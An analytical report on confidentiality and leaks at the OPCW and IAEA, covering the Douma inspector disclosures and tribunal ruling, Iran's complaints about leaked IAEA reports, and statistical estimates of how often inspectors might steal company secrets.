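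Henderson met the professors twice while he was on leave, exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account, and gave them a USB drive. The investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on it. The inquiry's report doesn't explain how the files reached the drive despite the OPCW's strict rules on copying.

Henderson also showed his assessment to at least seven OPCW staff who had no need to know its contents, and refused to identify them. When the assessment appeared online, he told officials that he was surprised but happy. The investigators did not have enough evidence that he had sent it to the website. By then the professors had also seen drafts, so many people could have passed on some version of it. The need-to-know rule is partly meant to limit the number of possible sources when a document leaks.

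According to the OPCW, Whelan kept approaching its staff after he left, to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, including with some who had no need to know it. The investigators also found that he knew about Henderson's paper before it was public, although Henderson finished it about six months after Whelan left. Again, they did not have enough evidence that he had sent it to the website.

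The evidence in the inquiry's report is much stronger against Henderson than against Whelan. Henderson gave outsiders a drive containing classified files. The disclosures that the inquiry held against Whelan were to people inside the OPCW, and its report doesn't specify what he told them or how many had no need to know. Such disclosures can still break the rules, since a secret is easier to leak when more people know it, but they do less harm than giving files to outsiders.

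The inquiry considered both inspectors' breaches "deliberate and premeditated" and therefore serious. It stressed that others had used Henderson's paper to cast doubt on the OPCW's competence and credibility. Most of that damage came from the paper's publication, which the inquiry could not attribute to either inspector. A news report's headline, *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*, could easily have led readers to think the inquiry had attributed the publication to them.

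The inquiry also left part of the leak unexplained. In October 2019 Whelan, under the pseudonym "Alex", told a sympathetic panel in Brussels that the OPCW had manipulated evidence. WikiLeaks published ten internal documents over the following weeks, while the inquiry was still running, but the inquiry's report doesn't mention them.

Arias censured both men. The OPCW also announced several measures to prevent further breaches:

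- compulsory confidentiality training for all staff;
- a yearly statement by each staff member about their confidentiality obligations;
- a review of the confidentiality policy and the manual of procedures, including a comparison with six other international organisations;
- a review of the code of conduct, which might add new duties to protect information.

These measures might prevent careless mistakes, but more training would probably not have stopped Henderson or Whelan, who had both signed secrecy agreements and knew the information was confidential. Technical limits on copying files to USB drives might have stopped Henderson.

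### The inspectors' account

Henderson explained his concerns on 20 January 2020 to a United Nations meeting that Russia had convened. In *Statement by Ian Henderson* (2020), a transcript of his remarks, he complained that in July 2018 the OPCW had created a "core team" and in effect dismissed the inspectors who had worked in Douma. He said that those inspectors already seriously doubted that a chemical attack had happened, and that his own engineering work over the next six months had increased his doubts. He also said that the final report didn't explain what new evidence had changed the conclusion.

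The OPCW replied that the mission did most of its analysis in those later months. Henderson hadn't seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the independent experts' assessments of the cylinders. The two sides also disagreed about how involved he had been in the investigation. Russia's summary of the meeting, in a document published by the United Nations (2020), describes him as a member of the mission's team in Douma, but the inquiry found that his name was not in any of the mission's mandates.

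Whelan complained mainly about the medical evidence. In June 2018 he and colleagues had consulted German military toxicologists. *'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026), an article that strongly supports Whelan, says the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of death because the victims seemed to have collapsed immediately and foamed at the mouth too quickly. The final report mentioned neither their opinion nor the meeting. In 2023 the OPCW cited a different toxicologist, who found the symptoms generally consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only selected witness accounts.

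The two sides also disagree about the mission's interim report of July 2018. Maté writes that Whelan protested at the last minute and stopped senior officials from issuing a distorted version. The OPCW replies that Whelan agreed in writing to the version it released. Both accounts could be true if Whelan's protest led to a compromise, but neither settles whether the final report should have mentioned the toxicologists.

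In an article for The Grayzone, a website that campaigned for him, Whelan described his attempts to raise the matter. He wrote to Arias in March 2019, soon after the final report, and received no answer. In April he asked a senior director to help arrange a meeting. The Director-General's chief of cabinet replied that protocol would make this difficult, but that Whelan could write again and might get a meeting, depending on what he wrote. Whelan objected that the chief of cabinet had been France's representative to the OPCW when France took part in missile strikes on Syria over the Douma attack.

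Arias replied by letter on 7 June, after Henderson's paper had appeared online. According to Whelan, Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement and didn't address his concerns. In August Whelan emailed two colleagues who had been with him at the meeting in Germany and asked them to help him reach Arias. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan learned the same day that he was a suspect in the leak.

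Whelan is describing his own case, but he says the chief of cabinet's reply comes from correspondence that the OPCW gave to a tribunal. The two colleagues already knew the toxicologists' opinion, so the email would have told them little new about it. However, the inquiry's findings also covered other conversations, and Whelan's account doesn't show that everyone he approached had a need to know.

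The OPCW also seems to have been inconsistent about when Whelan's need to know ended. It told the tribunal that he had handed over all his Douma material by 12 July 2018, and that the team leader was therefore right not to show him member states' questions about the interim report a few days later. But Arias's letter, as Whelan quotes it, said he had remained part of the team until 3 August. If so, he was still a member when the OPCW refused to show him questions about a report he had helped to write.

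### What the tribunal decided

Whelan challenged his punishment before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff. The tribunal ruled in his favour in about November 2025, according to Al-Bab, but the ruling attracted little attention until the end of April 2026. TRANSCEND Media Service, which republished Maté's article, links to the ruling as Judgment 5122.

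According to Almassian's summary in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal set aside two OPCW decisions against Whelan, from 2020 and 2022. It found that the OPCW hadn't properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process before punishing him. It ordered the OPCW to pay €20,000 in moral damages, which compensate for harm other than financial loss, and €2,000 in costs. Whelan had originally asked for €350,000.

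The ruling was about procedure. Almassian and Al-Bab disagree sharply about Douma, but they agree that the tribunal didn't decide what happened there. The ruling also doesn't mean that Whelan followed the confidentiality rules, because an employer can punish someone unfairly for something they really did.

Whelan and Maté consider the OPCW's arguments to the tribunal a second victory. The OPCW complained that Whelan's letters to Arias contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists, which the mission had not included in its published report. Maté calls this an admission that the OPCW buried the evidence. The complaint confirms that the mission left the information out, but doesn't show why. The OPCW probably made the point to show that the information was still secret when Whelan wrote about it.

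The OPCW has done little in public in response to the ruling. Al-Bab's article suggests that the tribunal wanted both the punishment and the inquiry's report withdrawn, while Maté mentions only the punishment. The report was still on the OPCW's website when Al-Bab wrote about the ruling in 2026. None of these accounts mentions an appeal by Henderson, and the decisions the tribunal set aside were about Whelan, so Henderson's censure presumably stands.

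The case shows why a company should want suspects to have a fair hearing. A censure and a ban on re-employment are two of the three punishments that the OPCW can impose on former staff. In Whelan's case, both failed after nearly six years because of the way the OPCW had imposed them. If the same thing happened with an inspector who had sold Calder's process, the inspector would go unpunished and receive damages, even if there was good evidence of the leak.

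### Dissent under secrecy rules

The OPCW forbids its staff to speak to the media, give talks or write about their work without permission, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*. They may discuss confidential matters only with colleagues who need to know. So an inspector who thinks a report leaves out important evidence can go to the team leader or the Director-General, but has few other options if they disagree.

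Even writing to the Director-General may be risky. Maté reports that the OPCW's allegations against Whelan included his two letters to Director-General Arias, who had a need to know about possible misconduct in one of the organisation's investigations. The OPCW might have had legitimate objections to how Whelan sent the letters, or to a former employee keeping and using Highly Protected information. But if staff can be punished for warning the Director-General, they have less reason to try official channels before going to the press.

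Arias told member states that the two inspectors were not whistleblowers but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". Henderson also rejected the word "whistleblower" and described himself as a former specialist with concerns. The label matters less than whether someone independent of the managers the inspectors criticised could have examined their concerns.

Whelan's supporters wanted member states to hear the inspectors. Syria similarly proposed an open debate on Douma, but Al-Bab reports that only Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua supported it. Most governments may have seen the proposal as an attempt to discredit the investigation, since Syria was the main suspect. A debate among governments would also have exposed confidential evidence to many more people, including Syrian officials.

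A better channel would be a small independent panel with access to the secret evidence. In Whelan's case, it could have read the notes of the meeting in Germany and asked the mission why it had left them out. Without naming the experts, it could then have told member states whether the mission had considered the toxicologists' opinion and had a scientific reason for omitting it. The Confidentiality Commission has some of the necessary independence, but its job is to consider breaches of confidentiality, not mistakes that confidentiality may be hiding.

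Such a panel might not have prevented the leak. Henderson began working with the professors in August 2018, more than six months before the final report, against a direct instruction. Whelan might not have accepted a panel's decision against him. But with a panel, the OPCW could have shown that someone outside its management had examined their concerns, which would have made its defence more convincing.

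Secrecy made that defence harder. The OPCW kept its witnesses and experts anonymous to protect them from retaliation and outside pressure. Al-Bab defends the Douma findings but argues that this lack of transparency left the OPCW vulnerable, because it expected people to trust experts whose reasoning they couldn't see. The OPCW could reply that Henderson's information was incomplete, but it couldn't publish everything he had missed.

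The OPCW's published list of measures after the leak included no new channel for dissent. Any further reforms are now up to Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor. In November 2026 Dallafior told member states that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). A small panel would cost little compared with inspections, but any new spending will be hard to arrange.

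### When a government is the source

The OPCW must also protect its secrets from its own member states. In April 2018, the month of the Douma attack, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to hack into the OPCW's wifi from a car park next to its headquarters. Arias said it was not the first time someone had targeted the organisation.

As a member of the OPCW, Russia receives information through official channels, but not everything in the secretariat's files. At the time, the OPCW was investigating the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning, and Russia's ally was the suspect in Douma, so Russia had an obvious interest in the evidence from both cases.

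The agents needed neither an OPCW identity card nor help from a disgruntled employee. Staff clearances and secrecy agreements don't protect against someone outside the building with an antenna. That requires technical measures, such as encrypting files and keeping the most sensitive systems off any network that a visitor's phone can reach.

The next day, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly read from a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal case. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but doesn't usually kill them. He suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals, rather than a Novichok, the type of nerve agent that Britain and the OPCW had identified. The Russian news agency Sputnik added that NATO countries had used BZ and that the OPCW's report hadn't mentioned it.

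The laboratory had detected BZ in a control sample, not in a sample from the Skripals. The OPCW explained a few days later that it had used the control to check the laboratories' work. If a laboratory fails to find a chemical that the OPCW has deliberately put in a control, its other results are less reliable. The OPCW had to reveal part of its quality control to correct Lavrov's conclusion.

Al-Bab doesn't explain how Lavrov obtained the report. If Russia received it legitimately, it breached its duty to protect confidential information when Lavrov read it out. If someone stole it or passed it on without permission, the OPCW or the laboratory had failed to protect it. Either way, Lavrov disclosed it in public, so the person responsible for the disclosure was easy to identify, which is rare for a leak.

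There may have been another leak to Russia over Douma. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before Henderson's paper appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter that made points about the cylinders very similar to those in the paper. Al-Bab takes this as a sign that Russia had already seen the paper, but Russian experts could have reached the same conclusions from published photographs.

The OPCW has little power to punish a government for a leak. It could censure Whelan and ban him from working there again, but it couldn't do either to Lavrov. Britain also couldn't have taken Russia to the Confidentiality Commission unless Russia agreed or the conference of member states referred the case.

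## Leaks and Iran's complaints at the IAEA

Iran has complained since at least 2005 that the IAEA lets Iranian nuclear secrets reach the press. Its fullest complaint was a February 2021 letter from its ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954. Gharibabadi recalled that Iran had protested in 2005 because Western media always got the Director General's confidential reports before the Board of Governors met. Iran had also asked the agency then to bear in mind that someone might attack Iran's nuclear sites.

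Gharibabadi argued that IAEA staff put too much detail in their reports and briefings, and that governments didn't keep the reports secret. He said the UN Security Council released some before the Board had decided to publish them. He also accused former officials of breaking their duty of confidentiality, but named only Olli Heinonen, the former safeguards chief who wanted the agency to report more openly on its inspections. The letter doesn't specify what Heinonen disclosed or identify any leaked report by title or date, so an outsider can't check the allegations from the letter alone.

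Iran made 13 requests. Some would have affected other governments very little, such as stamping the reports "confidential", adding a section on confidentiality to the agency's annual report, and investigating the complaints against Heinonen. Others would have reduced what governments and the public learn about Iran. Iran wanted the agency to leave detailed inspection results out of its reports, send them only to the Board's 35 members, and publish them only if Iran agreed. Iran also suggested a Confidentiality Commission like the OPCW's, to monitor how well the agency kept secrets and to settle disputes.

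The IAEA does not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one was a remark by its Director General, Rafael Grossi, at a news conference in Tehran in March 2023. According to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023), he said he was frustrated when confidential reports on Iran reached the press before their official release. He was expressing sympathy, not admitting that his staff were responsible, because once the agency has sent out a report, someone outside it may be the source of the leak.

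### A diplomat's copy of the enrichment plan

In July 2016 the Associated Press published parts of a plan that Iran had given the IAEA in confidence. The plan described how Iran would expand uranium enrichment after the first ten years of its 2015 agreement with six powers to limit its nuclear programme. Critics of the agreement could use the plan to argue that Iran could then make material for a bomb much faster. An American official replied that the time Iran needed to make the material would fall gradually and not immediately halve to six months, CBS News reported.

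Iran first blamed the IAEA. "We believe that the leak originated in the agency," said Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, according to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper. EA WorldView reported that he also suspected three countries of complicity. The IAEA denied leaking the information, according to the Financial Tribune's *IAEA Denies Leaking Iran's Confidential Info*.

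The AP's account fits the suspicion about governments better. A diplomat who had worked on Iran's nuclear programme for more than a decade supplied the document, and another diplomat with a copy confirmed it was genuine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*. Neither diplomat needed a source inside the IAEA. The six powers had all received copies, and the US Congress had received the plan as a secret or confidential section of the agreement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), an American research group.

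The AP showed that the document was genuine and that at least two diplomats had it, but nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The Financial Tribune reported that Iran asked the IAEA to tighten its security clearances, and that Kamalvandi said such documents contain industrial and commercial data. Stricter clearances at the IAEA would not have stopped a diplomat from leaking a government's copy.

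A similar dispute arose in 2015, when the AP obtained a confidential arrangement for inspecting Parchin, an Iranian military site. The arrangement called for Iranian experts to collect soil samples, photographs and video for the agency, according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. Reza Najafi, then Iran's ambassador, warned that Iran would not accept leaks "by anyone", which included governments as well as the agency.

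### Hundreds of possible sources

Most of the leaks Iran complains about are of the Director General's reports to the Board. In December 2020, for example, Reuters published details of a report that Iran planned to install three more cascades of an advanced centrifuge, the IR-2m, at its underground enrichment plant at Natanz, where the 2015 agreement allowed only the older IR-1. In Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*, Gharibabadi said the report was based on a confidential letter from Iran and complained that it reached the media before Board members could find it. Iran threatened legal action, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

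The speed of the leak may mean that it came from someone in the secretariat. But anyone with access to GovAtom, the agency's website for governments, could also have opened the report as soon as it appeared and phoned a journalist. By Iran's count, more than 1,000 people had access.

A simple calculation shows why such a wide distribution is risky even if nearly everyone is discreet. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people receive a report and each has a 0.1% chance of passing it to the press. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

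P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000

This is about 63%. If only the 35 Board members received the report, and each had four users, the chance would be about 13%. Limiting distribution to the Board, as Iran requested, would therefore probably reduce leaks, but most member governments would lose a source of information about Iran's compliance.

Download records do little to identify who leaked a report, because hundreds of innocent people open an important report on the day it appears. Hidden marks in each copy might identify the source if a newspaper printed the document, but journalists often describe a report they have "seen" without printing it, and they protect their sources. The same facts may also appear in the inspected country's letter, notes from a technical briefing and diplomats' messages home.

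The agency also can't search an embassy or make a diplomat answer questions, so it has to rely on the diplomat's government to investigate. That government may have approved the leak, for instance to put pressure on Iran before a Board meeting. Iran is also a member state with access to GovAtom, so it could be the source of a leak about itself.

These leaks often do less harm than the secrecy markings suggest, because the Board publishes many of the reports soon afterwards. The IAEA issued its report on Iran of 3 September 2025 "for official use only" and lifted the restriction on 11 September, so a leak would have made it public about a week early. But Iran also objects to the official publication, so the short gap would do little to satisfy it.

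### Data from an old server

Hackers can get IAEA information without a GovAtom account or a diplomat's help. In November 2012 a previously unknown group called Parastoo, a Persian name, posted the contact details of more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA. Two days later the agency acknowledged that someone had hacked one of its servers, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). The hackers wanted the experts to sign a petition for an investigation of Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre, and vaguely threatened those who refused.

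DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reported that the agency said it deeply regretted the theft and that the data came from an old server it had shut down some time before. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, noted in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) that nobody had wiped the server.

Parastoo soon claimed to have more information, including from a newer server. But according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*, Lewis thought that the stolen data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy and that the experts had nothing to do with safeguards. The group's Persian name and its demand about Israel made Iran an obvious suspect, but they don't prove a connection. The theft showed that the agency had been careless with an old machine, but there was no sign that the hackers had reached its inspection files.

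### The inspector who went to the Senate

In the best-known case of an IAEA inspector speaking out, long before Iran's complaints, the inspector gave information to his own government. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, told the Board that inspectors could have detected any diversion of plutonium. But Roger Richter, an American inspector, resigned and three days later testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iraq could have thwarted the inspections, according to JTA's *Nuclear Expert Says International Inspection Agency Could Not Have Detected an Iraqi*.

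Richter complained that inspectors had to give notice of their visits and had limited authority. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, he added that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had visited Iraq since 1976. He had therefore not inspected the reactor himself, and he based his criticism on the agency's procedures and what he had learned in its Middle East section. He still considered inspections essential and wanted governments to remove some of the limits on them.

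Richter had also warned his government privately before he testified in public. According to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*, a State Department spokesman admitted that Richter had sent a report to the American mission to the IAEA the year before, warning that Iraq planned to build a nuclear weapon. Richter was still an inspector at the time. The IAEA's staff rules forbade giving unpublished information to a government without authorisation, so sending the report was probably a more serious breach than the testimony, unless it contained only his own opinions.

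Richter doesn't seem to have acted for money. JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced up to Three* reports that he had recently accepted a five-year extension of his contract, which he gave up to testify. It also reports that Senator Alan Cranston presented IAEA documents to the committee the day before Richter spoke. Cranston argued from them that the reactor could have made enough plutonium for up to three bombs a year, probably without inspectors noticing. The documents may have come from the American government, which receives many of the agency's papers.

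The agency defended itself. In November 1981 two inspectors went back to the site and found 39 fuel assemblies containing about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which matched the earlier inspections. A note published with an article by Gruemm, the head of safeguards, reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of non-compliance. The inspection showed that Iraq had not diverted the fuel, but it couldn't settle the argument with Richter, who worried about plutonium the reactor might have made later.

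Secrecy rules made it hard for Richter, like the dissenting inspectors at the OPCW, to tell outsiders that inspections were inadequate. But Iraq could reasonably have asked whether other inspectors were also reporting to their own governments. An agency that employs people from its member states can't easily rule this out.

### Pages from Fordow

Iran made a much less dramatic complaint in 2025, about two inspectors who had taken some pages of a plant's design questionnaire to Vienna. They had kept the pages after inspecting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May, but should have returned them to the agency's working place at the plant. According to the IAEA's report of September 2025, the agency returned the pages to the Iranian authorities on 26 May, told Iran so in a letter the next day, and regretted the mistake.

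On 14 August Iran wrote that the inspectors had breached its safeguards agreement, and objected to their continued designation, which they need to work in the country. The IAEA called this unjustified. It acknowledged that the pages described parts of the plant's interior, but said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that there had been no breach of confidentiality.

The IAEA's defence is reasonable if nobody outside the agency saw the pages, but Iran still had grounds for complaint because the pages were away from Fordow for 12 days. The OPCW's rules treat careless handling as a violation even if nothing is disclosed. The IAEA hasn't published its detailed rules on breaches, so outsiders can't tell whether it also separates careless handling from disclosure, or what punishment would have been proportionate.

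After Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran also accused Grossi of an unauthorised disclosure. He had told interviewers that Iran's most highly enriched uranium was "still there, under the rubble or, in some cases, without rubble". IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* quotes Iran's mission in Vienna warning that such remarks could make the agency legally responsible. The remark was too vague to guide an attack, but the IAEA's Statute binds its head as well as its inspectors to confidentiality, and a country under attack has good reason to want inspectors to discuss where its uranium is only in private.

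### When the inspected country has the inspectors' papers

In May 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired highly confidential agency documents, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask in upcoming inspections.

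Such a leak can harm an inspection more than a leak to a newspaper. If officials know the questions in advance, they can agree on their answers, move equipment or clean a room. Iran could have obtained the papers by hacking, from a staff member or from another government, and the agency would need to know which to prevent another leak. The case weakens Iran's claim to defend confidentiality, but its complaints about other leaks could still be true.

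### A real fear and a useful accusation

Iran has good reasons to worry about confidentiality. In 2005 it warned that its nuclear sites might be attacked, and 20 years later Israel and the United States attacked them. In September 2026, Iran said earlier breaches at the IAEA had helped saboteurs attack inspected plants, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). This would be the most serious harm from any of these leaks, but Iran does not appear to have published evidence for it. Its enemies also have satellites and spies, so an attack on a known plant doesn't show that they used the inspectors' information.

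Accusations of leaking can also be useful to Iran. In October 2021 Kamalvandi said Iran would review its dealings with the IAEA if the disclosures continued, though work under the safeguards agreement would go on, according to IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021). In 2023 Iran withdrew the accreditation of eight inspectors and openly called this retaliation for "political abuses" by four Western governments, according to Persian Heritage's *Iran’s Exclusion of Inspectors ‘Extreme, Unjustified,’ UN Watchdog Says*. Iran sometimes removes inspectors for political reasons, and a mistake like the one at Fordow gives it a more respectable reason to do so.

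The timing of the Fordow complaint also suggests a tactical motive. Iran objected to the two inspectors 79 days after the agency had told it about the pages, and after the June attacks. That day it also sent the agency a draft of new inspection terms. Under those terms, the agency would have to request visits to undamaged sites case by case, and the two sides would negotiate access to damaged sites only after Iran had reported on them.

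However, an official who waits for a convenient moment to complain may still believe the complaint. One way to judge Iran's motive is to compare each demand with the harm Iran complained of. Sending reports to fewer people would make leaks less likely, whatever Iran's reasons for proposing it. Requiring Iran's consent to publication would protect its secrets but would also let it suppress criticism. Removing two inspectors who had mislaid some pages did very little to protect secrets, and the agency lost two people who knew the plant.

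### Inspections by December 2026

The dispute over leaks has made cooperation harder, but the attacks are the main reason inspectors can't get into Iran's bombed sites. The IAEA stopped inspections for safety reasons when the attacks began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on 9 September to resume cooperation, but Iran said it would suspend that agreement too after UN sanctions returned later that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

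Inspectors later visited each undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. But in February 2026 Iran told the agency that threats and attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February.

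In November, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, and the agency did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Iran also wrote to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The reward gives anyone who has worked on the Iranian files a strong reason to sell what they know, so Iran's concern was legitimate even without evidence that anyone had done so.

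The letter became public through a leak. The agency mentioned it in a confidential report sent to member states on 13 November. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) described the report the same day, including Iran's demand that nobody disclose or misuse its information. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) also covered the report that day, including the agency's warning about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but inspectors had never visited.

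Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

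Najafi, again Iran's ambassador in Vienna, replied that blaming Iran confused cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported that Eslami rejected the demands for inspections again at the end of November and called for condemnation of the attacks. Better protection for the agency's reports would remove one of Iran's grievances, but probably wouldn't be enough to get inspectors back into the bombed sites.

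## How well company secrets have been kept

The leaks over Syria and Iran were political, and nobody has shown that any of them helped a company copy a rival's process. The OPCW's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 don't mention any such case. They give the number of confidentiality breaches, but not how many involved company data.

### The breaches on record

In 2023 the OPCW's Office of Confidentiality and Security investigated 26 incidents that turned out to be breaches. The OPCW said that a member government had mishandled confidential information in 25 of them, and judged that these errors "did not have a high impact". Its report doesn't describe the 26th breach or give examples of the errors, though a government that sent a confidential declaration by ordinary email or post would have broken the rules.

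The OPCW itself assessed the impact as low. If a government sent a plant's capacity figures to the wrong address, the mistake would hardly affect the OPCW, but it could matter a great deal to the plant's owner if a competitor read them.

The office then trained National Authorities at regional meetings, and in 2024 the OPCW counted only 10 such errors. It also began labelling all its unclassified material "OPCW Official". In her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Deputy Director-General Melono (2024) said the label was for uniformity. It may also help staff notice when someone has forgotten to mark a confidential document, because unclassified documents now carry a mark too.

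Outsiders have also tried to break into the OPCW's computer systems and headquarters. In 2023 the office detected more than 3,600 attempts to hack OPCW accounts. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that between October 2025 and March 2026 the organisation blocked over 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign. In December 2021 a violent group forced its way into the headquarters and breached the secure area, but the OPCW (2023) reported that governments' confidential information "remained protected".

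These are only the attacks that the OPCW noticed. Given the OPCW's work on Syria and Ukraine, most of the skilled attackers probably wanted political evidence rather than chemical recipes. But a hacker who got in to read about Syria could also copy company declarations and sell them.

### A commission without a case

The Confidentiality Commission, which first met in September 1997, has probably never decided a case. The OPCW (2016) said that nobody had yet asked the commission to resolve a dispute, and the organisation doesn't appear to have announced a case since then. Its news about the commission mostly covers new chairs, reviews of procedure and exercises.

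The commission's members have therefore had to practise on invented disputes. In 2024 they worked through a mock case, first trying to get the two sides to settle and then acting as arbitrators. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that helps states settle disputes and acts as the commission's registry, assisted them for the first time. An account of the October 2025 meeting, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), lists the members and describes their role but mentions no dispute.

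The lack of cases is weak evidence that secrets are safe. A company can't bring a case itself, and its government may prefer to complain quietly to the Director-General. A company that has just lost control of a process also may not want to explain it to a panel of foreign experts, whose current members come from 20 countries, including China, Russia, Germany and Japan.

### The nuclear record

The IAEA's record is harder to judge because its public statements on safeguards cover whether states have diverted nuclear material, not whether the agency has lost a company's secrets. In 2021, Iran asked for a section on confidentiality in the agency's annual report, which suggests that the report didn't have one.

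The documented leaks reveal little about commercial secrets. The 2012 hackers published experts' contact details, and the people who wanted to read Iran's enrichment plan were interested in how soon Iran could make a bomb, not in its industrial data.

A theft by an inspector would do the most damage at an enrichment company, which has more to lose than most chemical companies. But no earlier theft by inspectors appears in the accounts of the long dispute over access to cascade halls or of Brazil's screens at Resende. The operators negotiated limits as a precaution, because they were worried about what inspectors could learn.

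### Nearly 5,000 inspections

OPCW inspectors had carried out at least 4,882 industry inspections by the end of 2025. This total adds the yearly figures from 2016 onwards to the 3,000 inspections completed by 21 August 2015 (OPCW, 2015), and leaves out the rest of 2015. Inspectors carried out 241 a year from 2016 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. The number rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024, and was 200 again in 2025, across 39 countries. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the Director-General has warned that travel costs and poor security may prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

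Suppose that none of these inspections led to a known theft of a company's secrets. If each inspection has the same chance *p* of leading to one, and the inspections are independent, the chance of *n* inspections without a theft is:

(1 − p)^n

If the rate of theft per inspection, *p*, were high, such a long clean record would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which the record would have only a 5% chance of happening, which is about 3/*n* for *n* inspections. For 4,882 inspections, the bound is about 0.06%, or one theft in every 1,600 inspections.

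This assumes that someone notices every theft and reports it. If people notice only a share *q* of thefts, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(nq)

| Share of thefts noticed (*q*) | Upper bound on the rate | Thefts this would mean in 4,882 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.12% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 30 |
| 1% | 6% | 300 |

A *q* of 10% seems reasonable for secrets that an inspector can memorize, but it is an assumption. At 10%, the clean record is compatible with up to one theft in about 160 inspections.

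The last column is 3 divided by *q*, however many inspections there have been. Another thousand clean inspections would therefore lower the possible rate of theft, but the OPCW could rule out 30 unnoticed thefts only by getting better at noticing theft.

The starting assumption of no known theft could also be wrong, because the OPCW hasn't described the 26th breach of 2023. If an inspector stole a company's process in that case, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, raising the bound at a *q* of 10% from 0.6% to about 1%. A different guess about *q* would change the estimate much more than one known theft would.

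### Some inspections reveal more than others

The calculation treats all inspections alike, but most are at plants that make only unlisted chemicals (130 of 200 in 2025). In 2024 an inspection at such a plant took about eight inspector-days on average, while one at a Schedule 2 plant like Calder Inks took 18. Inspectors at Schedule 2 plants have more time to learn secrets and more reason to look at production records.

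Between 2023 and 2025, 140 of 596 industry inspections were at Schedule 2 plants. If the share was the same in earlier years, there have been about 1,150 such inspections in all. With a *q* of 10%, the upper bound for these inspections is 2.6%, about four times the bound for all inspections.

The record is even thinner for samples, which can contain traces of how a company makes its product. From 2015 to 2024, inspectors took and analysed samples in only 55 of 1,923 industry inspections, and in none in 2021 and 2022. Even if someone would have noticed every theft, 55 inspections without a known theft put an upper bound of about 5% on the share of inspections with sampling that lead to one. If people notice only one theft in ten, the bound is over 50%. The thousands of inspections without sampling offer little further reassurance to companies worried about it.

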